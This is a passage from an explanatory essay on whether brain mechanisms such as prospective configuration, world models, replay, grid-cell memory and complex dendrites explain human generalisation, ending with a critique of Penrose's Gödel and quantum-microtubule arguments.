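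Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, propose that the brain learns by prospective configuration, in which the network's activity first settles into a pattern that fits the correct answer better, and the parameters then change to make that pattern permanent. In backpropagation, the parameters change first and the activity changes as a result.

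Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has injured an ear. It should now expect less sound but just as much smell. Suppose a unit for the sight of the river connects to a hidden unit, which connects to one unit for sound and another for smell. If the first unit has a value of 1 and all three connections have a strength of 1, the network predicts 1 for both sound and smell. The correct values are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

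Backpropagation weakens both the connection from sight to the hidden unit and the connection from the hidden unit to sound, because both contributed to the error. With a step size of 0.2, each falls to 0.8. The network's prediction for sound improves to $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, but its prediction for smell, which had been right, also falls to 0.8.

With prospective configuration, the hidden unit's activity $h$ first moves to the value that minimises the total mismatch, or energy:

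$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(h-1)^2 + (0-h)^2 + (1-h)^2\right]$$

The three terms compare $h$ with what the sight predicts, the missing sound with what $h$ predicts, and the smell with what $h$ predicts. The energy is lowest at $h = 2/3$. At that value the network would predict too little smell, so learning strengthens the connection to smell. Each connection changes by the step size times the mismatch at its end times the activity at its start. The connection from sight falls to 0.93, the one to sound falls to 0.91, and the one to smell rises to 1.04. The network now predicts 0.85 for sound and 0.97 for smell. This is a smaller step than before, but the prediction for smell has fallen only a sixth as much as the one for sound, compared with more than half as much with backpropagation.

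Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration worked better than backpropagation when networks had few examples, updated after every example or alternated between two tasks. It also reproduced some human behaviour. In one experiment, people learned to resist a push in one direction when the background was blue and in the other direction when it was red. When the push they had learned with blue later came with red, their response to blue changed too. Prospective configuration predicts this change in the response to blue, but backpropagation does not.

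Most of the networks in these comparisons were tiny, with 32 units in each hidden layer. Song and colleagues chose them partly because much larger networks scored over 95 per cent on the same pictures whichever way they learned. If the advantage disappears in large networks, it would be of little use to the developers of leading models.

Later researchers have tried to scale up predictive coding, the kind of network that Song and colleagues mainly used. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) found that it roughly matched backpropagation in networks of up to seven layers but fell behind in deeper ones. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) closed much of that gap by changing how activity settles and how parameters are updated. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) trained networks of more than 100 layers, but on simple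 tasks. *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (Seely and Gould, 2026) introduced a variant that matched backpropagation on small pictures of clothes in networks of up to 128 layers, including deep, narrow ones in which ordinary predictive coding did worse.

The largest success so far is a ten-layer network that Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained on the full ImageNet collection in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 13.23 per cent of pictures, compared with 12.20 per cent with backpropagation. But their method pushed the output only very slightly towards the correct answer, which makes the parameter changes nearly the same as backpropagation's. Song and colleagues had identified such tiny pushes as a restriction that prevents prospective configuration. Seely and Gould's variant also loses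 prospective configuration as it settles.

There may be a general reason for this. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) proved in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* that predictive coding approaches backpropagation as simplified networks become much wider than they are deep, given settings that keep large networks stable. They found consistent results in brief tests on more realistic networks, including transformers. They suggest that the brain may be wide enough for this to apply, since the cortex has only six layers and each neuron has thousands of synapses. If so, predictive coding would help explain how the brain could do something like backpropagation, but not why people need less data than networks.

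The advantage may survive in some networks. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) predicts that it should be greatest in deep, narrow networks and in networks that have already had some training. The last case is the most interesting, because developers often train existing models further on scarce data. But the theory covers only simplified networks, and the experiments used small ones. *Local processors*, a review of what dendrites might contribute to AI, notes that brain-like learning rules have yet to match backpropagation on large language models.

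### Practising inside a world model

People can imagine the results of an action before deciding whether to take it. A program can do something similar with a world model, a learned simulation of its environment. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns to predict what will happen next in a game. One part then practises choosing actions inside these predictions, while another estimates how well things are going. DreamerV3 worked on more than 150 tasks without any adjustment between them, and was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human examples.

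Dreamer 4 (2025) learned Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, practised only inside its own simulation, and then collected diamonds in the real game. Earlier methods had used a hundred times as much data and done substantially worse. Dreamer 4 needed the players' keyboard and mouse actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours to learn most of what it could about the effects of actions. This resembles how people learn by watching, since they see what happens without knowing exactly which muscles the other person moved.

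EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses its world model to look ahead before each move, and revisits old experience as the model improves. It learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. Its average score was 2.43 and its median 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human benchmark scores 1. The median is fairer because a few very high scores pull up the average, and it is still above the human benchmark. That benchmark comes from a professional games tester who had also practised each game for about two hours. So in a simple enough environment, networks already learn from roughly as little real experience as a person does.

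EfficientZero V2 still does badly in some games where rewards are rare. A world model cannot help a program plan for a reward it has never come across, whereas people already expect keys to open doors. Combining world models with curiosity or built-in expectations might help, and DreamerV3 already works with some curiosity signals.

Byrnes argues that simulated experience should be counted along with real experience. AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games against itself. He says that number would still be important for understanding how it learns even if it had played all but a hundred of the games in a learned simulation. People have to stop paying attention to the world while they imagine or remember something, which limits their time for such practice. This is a good reason to doubt that huge amounts of mental practice explain why people learn quickly, but it does not matter much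 to a developer with little data and plenty of computing power.

Nobody has shown that a world model can do the same for everything a language model does. Developers have little need for one in programming, because running the code takes few resources and is more accurate than predicting the result. A negotiation or a scientific experiment is much harder to simulate. People also plan in large steps, such as getting to the airport, while most of these programs simulate one small action at a time. Waymo and Tesla already train their driving systems inside learned world models, but this has not been enough to close the gap in driving.

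### Replay and continual learning

When a rat rests after running through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire again in the order of the run, or in reverse. A long-standing theory is that the hippocampus records events immediately and replays them to the cortex, which learns from them slowly. This would protect older knowledge. If a network learns to recognise dogs and then trains only on cats, it changes parameters that it uses to recognise dogs. If it continues to train on some of the dog pictures as well, its errors on them push those parameters towards values that work for both.

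Networks have used replay for years. The 2013 Atari-playing program stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them, and DreamerV3 and EfficientZero V2 also reuse old experience. Networks can keep exact recordings, which gives them an advantage over the brain. But replay alone does not enable a language model to keep learning while it is in use. Developers would also need a reliable way to decide which new experiences should change the model's parameters without damaging its other abilities. Prospective configuration also reduces forgetting, but so far only in small networks.

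Transformer's article on continual learning identified the hippocampus as what networks are missing. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who had suffered damage to the hippocampus early in life. They could hardly remember everyday events, yet they attended ordinary schools and acquired language, literacy and general knowledge in the low-average to average range. The damage was not total, and three people are a very small sample. Still, the cases suggest that a person can learn a great deal about the world without a normal hippocampus, so the hippocampus is a poor candidate for the main source of human generalisation.

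### A memory that works at any length

In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2027) make a more specific proposal about the hippocampus, concerning procedures such as addition. A child who has added only small numbers can go on to add large ones, and they argue that this ability depends on what the learner looks at when deciding what to do.

A learner could reverse a string of letters in at least two ways. One is to store each letter with its position number, then look up the positions in reverse order. A learner that has practised this only on strings of up to 40 letters has never used position 41 and may respond unpredictably there. Another is to move a counter forward by one for each letter heard. To answer, the learner recalls the letter it heard the last time the counter showed its current value, says that letter, and moves the counter back by one. This second method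 depends only on whether two counter values match, so a longer string presents no new kind of situation.

The counter can consist of several rings that turn together. Rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions return to the same combination only after $2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 7 \times 11 = 2{,}310$ steps, although they have 28 positions in total. He and Wu identify these rings with grid cells, which fire in regular patterns as an animal moves, and the stored records with the hippocampus.

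They built such a memory and trained a network to control it. On fifteen tasks, they trained the network on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested it on inputs of 41 to 500. It solved nine, including reversal and binary addition. Transformers and LSTMs (an older design that reads one symbol at a time) both failed on five of those nine. After training on strings of at most five symbols, and with larger rings added later, the network reversed a string of a million symbols without a mistake. Exact matching was essential. When the memory blended similar records, scores on the tasks that needed it fell to between 48 and 71 per cent at length 500.

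People supplied the memory in these experiments, and the network learned only to use it. This shows that a suitable bias removes a limit, but not that ordinary training would find the bias. The same is true of the shared weights that let a network copy odd numbers. The network also failed at six tasks, including multiplication and evaluating arithmetic with brackets. The transformers were very small and had to answer without writing out their steps.

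The link to human generalisation is less certain. Hardly anyone can hear forty letters and say them backwards, so people do not run such a procedure on sequences of any length. They can apply the rule with pencil and paper, but then they store much of the sequence on the paper instead of remembering it. He and Wu make predictions that neuroscientists could test, for example that damage to the part of the brain with the largest-scale grid cells should shorten the longest sequence an animal can remember exactly.

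Even if He and Wu are right about the brain, networks can evidently use the same method. The controller in these experiments was a network trained by gradient descent. They also cite work by Guo and colleagues (2026), in which transformers that marked positions with cycles of 5, 7, 11 and 13 copied strings of up to 5,005 symbols, the product of the four cycle lengths.

### What engineers have copied so far

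| Mechanism | Has anyone built it into a network? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring compressed through a genome | Yes, mostly in small image networks | A better start, but no faster learning |
| A single cortical algorithm | No, because nobody knows what it is | Untested |
| Innate rewards | Only a few, such as curiosity | Better exploration; the full human set is untested |
| Prospective configuration | Yes | Gains in small networks; the large versions behave much like backpropagation |
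| Planning inside a world model | Yes | Near-human or better data efficiency in many games, but no general version |
| Replay | Yes, widely | Less forgetting; language models still don't normally learn while in use |
| Spatial memory made of rings | Yes, with the memory built by hand | Very long inputs on some simple procedures; untested on everyday tasks |

World models and replay are the clearest examples of brain mechanisms that have been copied successfully, and both work in networks that learn by gradient descent. No mechanism that researchers have described precisely enough to build has turned out to be impossible for a network. This is some evidence against the view that human generalisation depends on features networks cannot replicate, but it is limited, because a mechanism that no network could have would probably also be one that nobody had managed to build. Engineers have also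 mostly tested these mechanisms one at a time, whereas the brain uses them together. A network that combined innate expectations, curiosity, a world model and a lasting memory might need much less data than the separate results suggest.

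## Whether neurons do something that computers cannot

The brain mechanisms that engineers have copied so far concern how neurons connect and learn. Someone could accept all those results and still think that differences between living neurons and artificial units limit how well neural networks can generalise. An artificial unit adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the total. If a living neuron does something that no program can reproduce, and people need it to handle new cases, better wiring or training will not remove that limit.

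### Is the human brain unusual among brains?

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by turning brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, staining the ones from neurons, and counting those in a small sample. This method gives an estimate of about 86 billion neurons for the average human brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that 16 billion of them, or 19 per cent, are in the cortex, which is a typical share for a mammal.

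Herculano-Houzel's group concludes in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* that the human brain follows the same rules as other primate brains and is remarkable mainly for its total number of neurons. Larger primate brains have more neurons, but the neurons stay roughly the same size. In rodents the neurons get larger too, so a rodent brain with the human total of 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. Elephants have 257 billion, more than people do, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found 97.5 per cent of them in the cerebellum. The elephant cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours.

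On this account, the step from apes to people was more like enlarging a network than adding a new kind of unit. But the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, because a 2014 count found about 37 billion in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human figure. Researchers also disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, is proportionally larger in humans. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old estimate that it makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex and 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's. Herculano-Houzel's group reported in 2016 that the prefrontal cortex holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both people and other primates.

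People have some genes that apes lack. Mice given one of them, SRGAP2C, form more connections between cortical neurons, and in a 2021 study such mice were better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that extra copies of one protein segment drove the growth in neuron numbers in monkeys, apes and people. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation, which prolong growth before birth, may have contributed too. These genetic changes mostly affect how many neurons and connections a brain has, and engineers can vary both in a neural network.

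Human neurons also differ from those of rodents. Two reviews collect the measurements: *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (Tore, Monni and colleagues, 2026) and *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025).

| Property of cortical neurons | Human | Rodent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length of a cell's dendrites (input branches) | 11.6 mm | 5.5 mm | Tore and colleagues |
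| Fastest rhythm in the input that the cell's firing can follow | Up to 1,000 cycles a second | About 100 to 200 | Tore and colleagues |
| Sites that release chemical signals, per active zone of a synapse | About 6 | About 1.6 | Tore and colleagues |
| Parts of the dendrites that can respond independently, in simulations | About 25 | 14 | Shapira and colleagues |

These are differences of degree, and not every part of the cortex shows them. Tore and colleagues note that some basic electrical properties in layer 5 are similar in people and rodents. The human tissue also comes from patients who had surgery for epilepsy or tumours. Comparisons with rodents can't show what is unique to people, because apes might have the same cells. A 2021 study compared layer 5 neurons from ten mammals, including monkeys. Nine species followed a common rule relating cell size to the density of certain ion channels,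 but human neurons had far fewer channels than the rule predicted. Human cells may therefore be unusual in some ways, although having fewer channels might mainly save energy.

None of this settles how brains compare with networks. Every mammal might have a brain feature that networks cannot have. That feature would not set people apart from other mammals, but it could still put networks at a disadvantage.

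### What a single dendrite can compute

In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues found an unexpected electrical response in human dendrites that was strongest when the input just reached a threshold and weaker when the input was stronger. In their simulations, a dendrite with this response could compute exclusive-or, responding to either of two inputs but not to both together.

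An ordinary threshold unit can't respond to each of two inputs alone but stay silent when both or neither are present. Such a unit responds when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is greater than a threshold $t$, where each input $x$ is 0 or 1. It stays silent when both inputs are 0 only if $t$ is at least 0. It responds to each input alone only if $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both greater than $t$. Since $t$ is at least 0, the sum of the weights is then also greater than $t$, so the unit responds to both inputs together. Networks normally solve this problem with an extra layer.

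Georgescu, Ionescu and colleagues (2020), in *Non-linear Neurons with Human-like Apical Dendrite Activations*, instead gave a single unit a response like the dendrite's:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x)\,e^{1-x}$$

If each input has a weight of 5 and 4 is subtracted from the total, $x$ is −4 for no input, 1 for either input alone and 6 for both. The outputs are then 0, 1 and 0.04, which round to the 0, 1 and 0 of exclusive-or. One change to a formula was therefore enough to copy this property of human dendrites. Networks built from such units also did better than ordinary ones on five datasets of pictures, speech and text.

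The ability of dendrites to compute exclusive-or may not be unique to humans. Matthew Larkum, one of Gidon's co-authors, cautioned in a news report reprinted by ECN Berlin that almost nothing is known about these dendrites in other species. Magó, Kis and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Distinct dendritic Ca2+ spike forms produce opposing input-output transformations*, that dendrites in the rat hippocampus have more than one kind of calcium spike, with opposite effects on the cell's output. This is not the same as computing exclusive-or, but rat dendrites are evidently complex too.

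### Copying a whole neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained networks to predict, to the millisecond, when a simulated neuron would fire. For a textbook neuron that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, a network with one hidden unit was enough. A detailed simulation of a rat cortical neuron required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that amplify a signal when neighbouring synapses are also active.

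The seven-layer network had an AUC of 0.9911. This means that, given a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not, the network gave the first a higher probability of firing about 99% of the time. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), adds that the network did well on inputs far outside its training distribution. The network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation.

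Human neurons are harder to copy. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, trained the same three-layer network on simulations of 12 human and 12 rat neurons. They defined a complexity index that rises as the network's score falls:

$$\text{index} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-\text{AUC})\big)$$

The human cells averaged 0.380 on the index and the rat cells 0.224. The total area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the index, and the gap shrank when the researchers gave all the cells rat synapses. The final version of the study appeared in July 2026. Idan Segev, one of the study's leaders, called a single human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device" in AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*.

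The index makes small differences in the network's AUC look large. One human cell has an index of 0.43 and one rat cell 0.19, but the network's AUC was 0.993 for the human cell and 0.998 for the rat cell. The network scored above 0.99 on all 24 cells, according to the full results in Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*.

A score above 0.99 still allows many mistakes because neurons are silent most of the time. The cells in the test fired once a second on average, so a network that wrongly predicted firing in only 0.2 per cent of the silent milliseconds would produce about two false spikes for every real one. In *The secret to human cognition*, Dolan (2026) also points out that the researchers copied simulated cells rather than living ones, and that the simulations left out some of the ion channels in real dendrites.

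A more important gap is that the synapses in these simulations had fixed strengths, so the networks copied how a neuron responds but not how it changes as the brain learns. If human generalisation depends on those changes, these experiments haven't tested the mechanism responsible for it.

### What the copies cost

The first good copy of a rat neuron had about 10 million parameters. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) copied the same cell with 53,000 parameters, using a unit with several internal memories that fade at different speeds. A version that first added up neighbouring inputs, as a branch of a dendrite does, needed only 8,000.

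If copying each of the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex took 10 million parameters, a copy of the whole cortex would need 160,000 trillion, or 32,000 times Patel's figure for a leading model. At 8,000 parameters per neuron, it would need 128 trillion, or about 26 times Patel's figure. Both totals are probably too low, because human cells are harder to copy and the copied cell had only 1,278 inputs. But the estimate per neuron fell more than a thousandfold in three years because researchers found a better design for the copy.

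Because neurons are complex, imitating a brain takes more computation than its number of cells suggests. That does not show that imitation is impossible, since the evidence for the complexity is a neural network that imitates the cell. To support the claim that neurons do something no program can do, someone would have to identify a part of a cell's behaviour that networks keep getting wrong, however large they are.

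Complex units may also be useful in themselves. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built whole networks from such units and tested how best to divide a fixed number of parameters between adding units and making each unit more complex. The best design was a compromise between the two. When they quadrupled the number of parameters for predicting text, the best design they found went from 512 units with 15 memories each to 1,024 units with 25 each. This is evidence that today's very simple units may waste parameters, but it is only weak evidence about unfamiliar cases, because the test text came from the same source as the training text.

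Two other results are closer to the question of generalisation. Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, wired image networks the way dendrites receive their inputs, and these networks were less prone to fit accidental details of their training pictures. *Avoiding Catastrophe* describes a network with artificial dendrites that learned several tasks much better than a plain network with 500,000 more parameters. This is evidence that a dendrite does more than the work of some extra units. However, *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* argues that dendrites help to reduce the resources neurons need to communicate, which would make them partly a solution to a problem of living tissue. In any case, engineers added the dendrites to the networks in these studies, so dendrites do not meet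 the condition that the feature be impossible to add.

### A fly brain made of simplified neurons

Copying every detail of a neuron may also be unnecessary. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the central brain of a fruit fly, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They took the wiring from electron microscope images of a real brain, but used the textbook model of a neuron, which Beniaguev and colleagues could copy with one unit. Each synapse either excited or inhibited the next cell, and a single adjustable number set the strength of all the synapses.

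When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. Switching on the neurons that detect bitterness suppressed this response, as it does in real flies. The simulation also predicted which other neurons would trigger feeding, and the researchers tested this by activating or silencing those neurons in living flies. About nine in ten of the simulation's predictions were correct. The simulation also identified a circuit that makes the fly clean its antennae.

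Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's visual system differently in the same year. They kept the wiring between 64 cell types fixed and used gradient descent to set the unknown properties of the cells and synapses, training the network to detect motion in videos. The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies of real flies, although they had not trained it on any recordings of neurons.

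These results suggest that wiring explains a good deal of what a brain does, even when the simulated neurons are very crude. They are weaker evidence about people, because Shiu's simulation didn't learn anything, feeding is a fairly fixed behaviour, and a human brain has over 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The fly results still make it less likely that every brain depends on some process inside the cell that a program leaves out.

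### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose thinks neurons do something that computers cannot, and his argument starts from mathematics instead of biology. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose uses a closely related result by Alan Turing about whether a program will ever stop. The argument in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind* runs roughly as follows.

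1. Suppose a program A captures everything mathematicians can establish about which programs run forever. People have numbered all programs that take a number as input. Given the numbers $q$ and $n$, A stops only if it has established that program $q$ runs forever on input $n$. Suppose also that A is never wrong.
2. Now use A only for cases in which the two numbers are the same. This procedure takes a single number, so it is itself on the list, say as program $k$.
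3. Ask what program $k$ does on input $k$. By definition, it does what A does when given $k$ and $k$. If it stopped, A would have established that it runs forever, which would be wrong. So it runs forever, and A never stops to report this.
4. We have just worked out that program $k$ runs forever on input $k$, which A cannot establish.
5. So A does not capture everything mathematicians can establish. The same goes for any other program, so mathematical understanding is not computation.

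The first three steps are sound, but the fourth has a problem. We have shown only that program $k$ runs forever *if* A is never wrong, and a program can show that too. To go further than A, we would have to know that A is never wrong. If A described our own reasoning, we would have to know that our own reasoning is never wrong.

People don't know that their own reasoning is consistent, and there is some evidence that it isn't. Gottlob Frege spent much of his career on a logical system whose axioms he believed were all truths of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that the system was contradictory. Hilary Putnam made the point about consistency in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Turing had already observed in 1947 that the theorems imply nothing about how much intelligence a machine can display if it is allowed to make mistakes.

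Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that he is concerned with what they would accept after careful reflection. This reply is weaker than it seems, because a program that describes a mathematician's brain would be so complicated that the mathematician could look at it without being able to tell whether it was reliable, or even that it described them. The philosopher David Chalmers also argued in 1995 that assuming we know our own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a program.

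An example from the philosopher C. H. Whiteley makes the limit look much less impressive. It uses the sentence "Penrose cannot consistently assert this sentence" (Whiteley's version named John Lucas, a philosopher who had published a similar argument in 1961). Everyone else can see that the sentence is true and say so, but Penrose can't say so without contradicting himself. It would be odd to conclude that everyone else has a power of understanding that Penrose lacks. By Shah's rule, an argument that finds the same kind of limit in people is no reason to think machines are worse.

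It took until 2024 to determine which Turing machines with five states and two symbols run forever, even though these are tiny programs. The online group that did it relied heavily on computer searches and a computer-checked proof. If people could tell which programs run forever in a way that no program can, one might expect them to be good at it.

### Quantum states in a warm brain

If Penrose's argument were correct, the brain would need a physical process that no program can simulate. Ordinary quantum physics does not provide one, because a conventional computer can calculate the probabilities of what a quantum system will do, although this may take extremely long. Penrose therefore proposes new physics. In quantum theory, a particle can be in a combination of two states, called a superposition, until it collapses into one of them. He suggests that gravity causes this collapse and that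 the outcome is not computable. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposes that this collapse happens in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape.

The best-known objection is that superpositions would not last long enough, because contact with surrounding molecules quickly destroys them (decoherence). In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about $10^{-20}$ seconds, and one in a microtubule about $10^{-13}$ seconds. A neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, ten billion times as long as the microtubule estimate. These estimates give some support to Ngo's remark that the brain is too messy for quantum effects to matter.

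Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had not analysed their theory. He had assumed that the superposed states were much further apart than the theory proposed, and states that are closer together disturb their surroundings less. With this and other corrections, they calculated that the superposition would last between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ seconds. They then argued that ordered water and a gel around the microtubules could extend this to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second, long enough to affect neurons.

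They were right that Tegmark's figure depends on the model. But they argued that his formula does not apply to their theory, partly because it implies that superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, yet they used that formula for their first estimate. Their longer estimate depends on protection that nobody had measured. The two sides' figures for microtubules differ by up to a factor of a trillion, so calculation alone would not settle the dispute.

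Warm tissue does not rule out every quantum effect. Some birds probably sense the Earth's magnetic field through a quantum process in a protein in their eyes. More recent experiments on microtubules have also found effects that interest Hameroff's supporters:

- In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues reported that energy from light travels about 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule, further than they had expected, and that two anaesthetics reduced this distance. The protein units of a microtubule are about 8 nanometres long, so the energy did not get far.
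- In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues found that microtubules glow more efficiently under ultraviolet light than their separate proteins do. This fits a quantum effect called superradiance, in which many molecules give off light together.
- Also in 2024, Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. The rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. The drug could have done this without any quantum effect, since microtubules also carry materials around the cell.

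None of these experiments detected a quantum computation, or showed that a quantum state in a microtubule changes when a neuron fires. The proposed physics also has problems. In 2020, physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported that they had looked for the faint radiation that the simplest theory of gravitational collapse predicts and had not found it. Penrose's own version does not necessarily predict this radiation, so the result does not rule it out, but there is no positive evidence for it either.

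### Would quantum effects explain better generalisation?

Suppose that neurons do carry out quantum computations on what people see and hear. A quantum learner turns a set of examples into guesses, each with a certain probability. A conventional computer with enough time could calculate those probabilities from the same examples and guess accordingly. Quantum processing could therefore let the brain reach its conclusions sooner. But it could not let the brain learn more from the examples than a conventional computer could in principle, so it is a poor explanation of why people need so little data.

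Quantum effects in the brain could matter in practice, because a conventional computer might need far too much time to simulate them. Describing 50 two-state quantum components takes about $10^{15}$ numbers, and each further component doubles that. If the brain used thousands of them together, nobody could simulate it exactly. But engineers would then have a reason to run networks on quantum computers, so this would be a limit of today's hardware and not of what a network can learn.

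A non-computable process would be a stronger obstacle. Penrose has allowed that people might one day build a device that uses the same physics, though he would not call it a computer. More importantly, the human advantage in generalisation does not seem to require such a process. Networks already generalise to some degree without one, and the remaining differences are in how much data they need and how often they make mistakes. Penrose's argument is instead about statements that no reliable program could ever establish.

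Penrose and Hameroff's theory is mainly about consciousness, which is why its supporters are interested in experiments with anaesthetics. An anaesthetised person also cannot solve unfamiliar problems, but anaesthetics disturb many brain processes at once, so this doesn't show that consciousness and the ability to solve such problems have the same cause. Penrose connects them by arguing that real understanding requires awareness. If he is right, a network that learns an unfamiliar ARC game in fewer moves than most people either has some awareness or does so without real understanding. Either way, it has generalised to a new game, so even if only living things are conscious, that doesn't limit what networks can learn.
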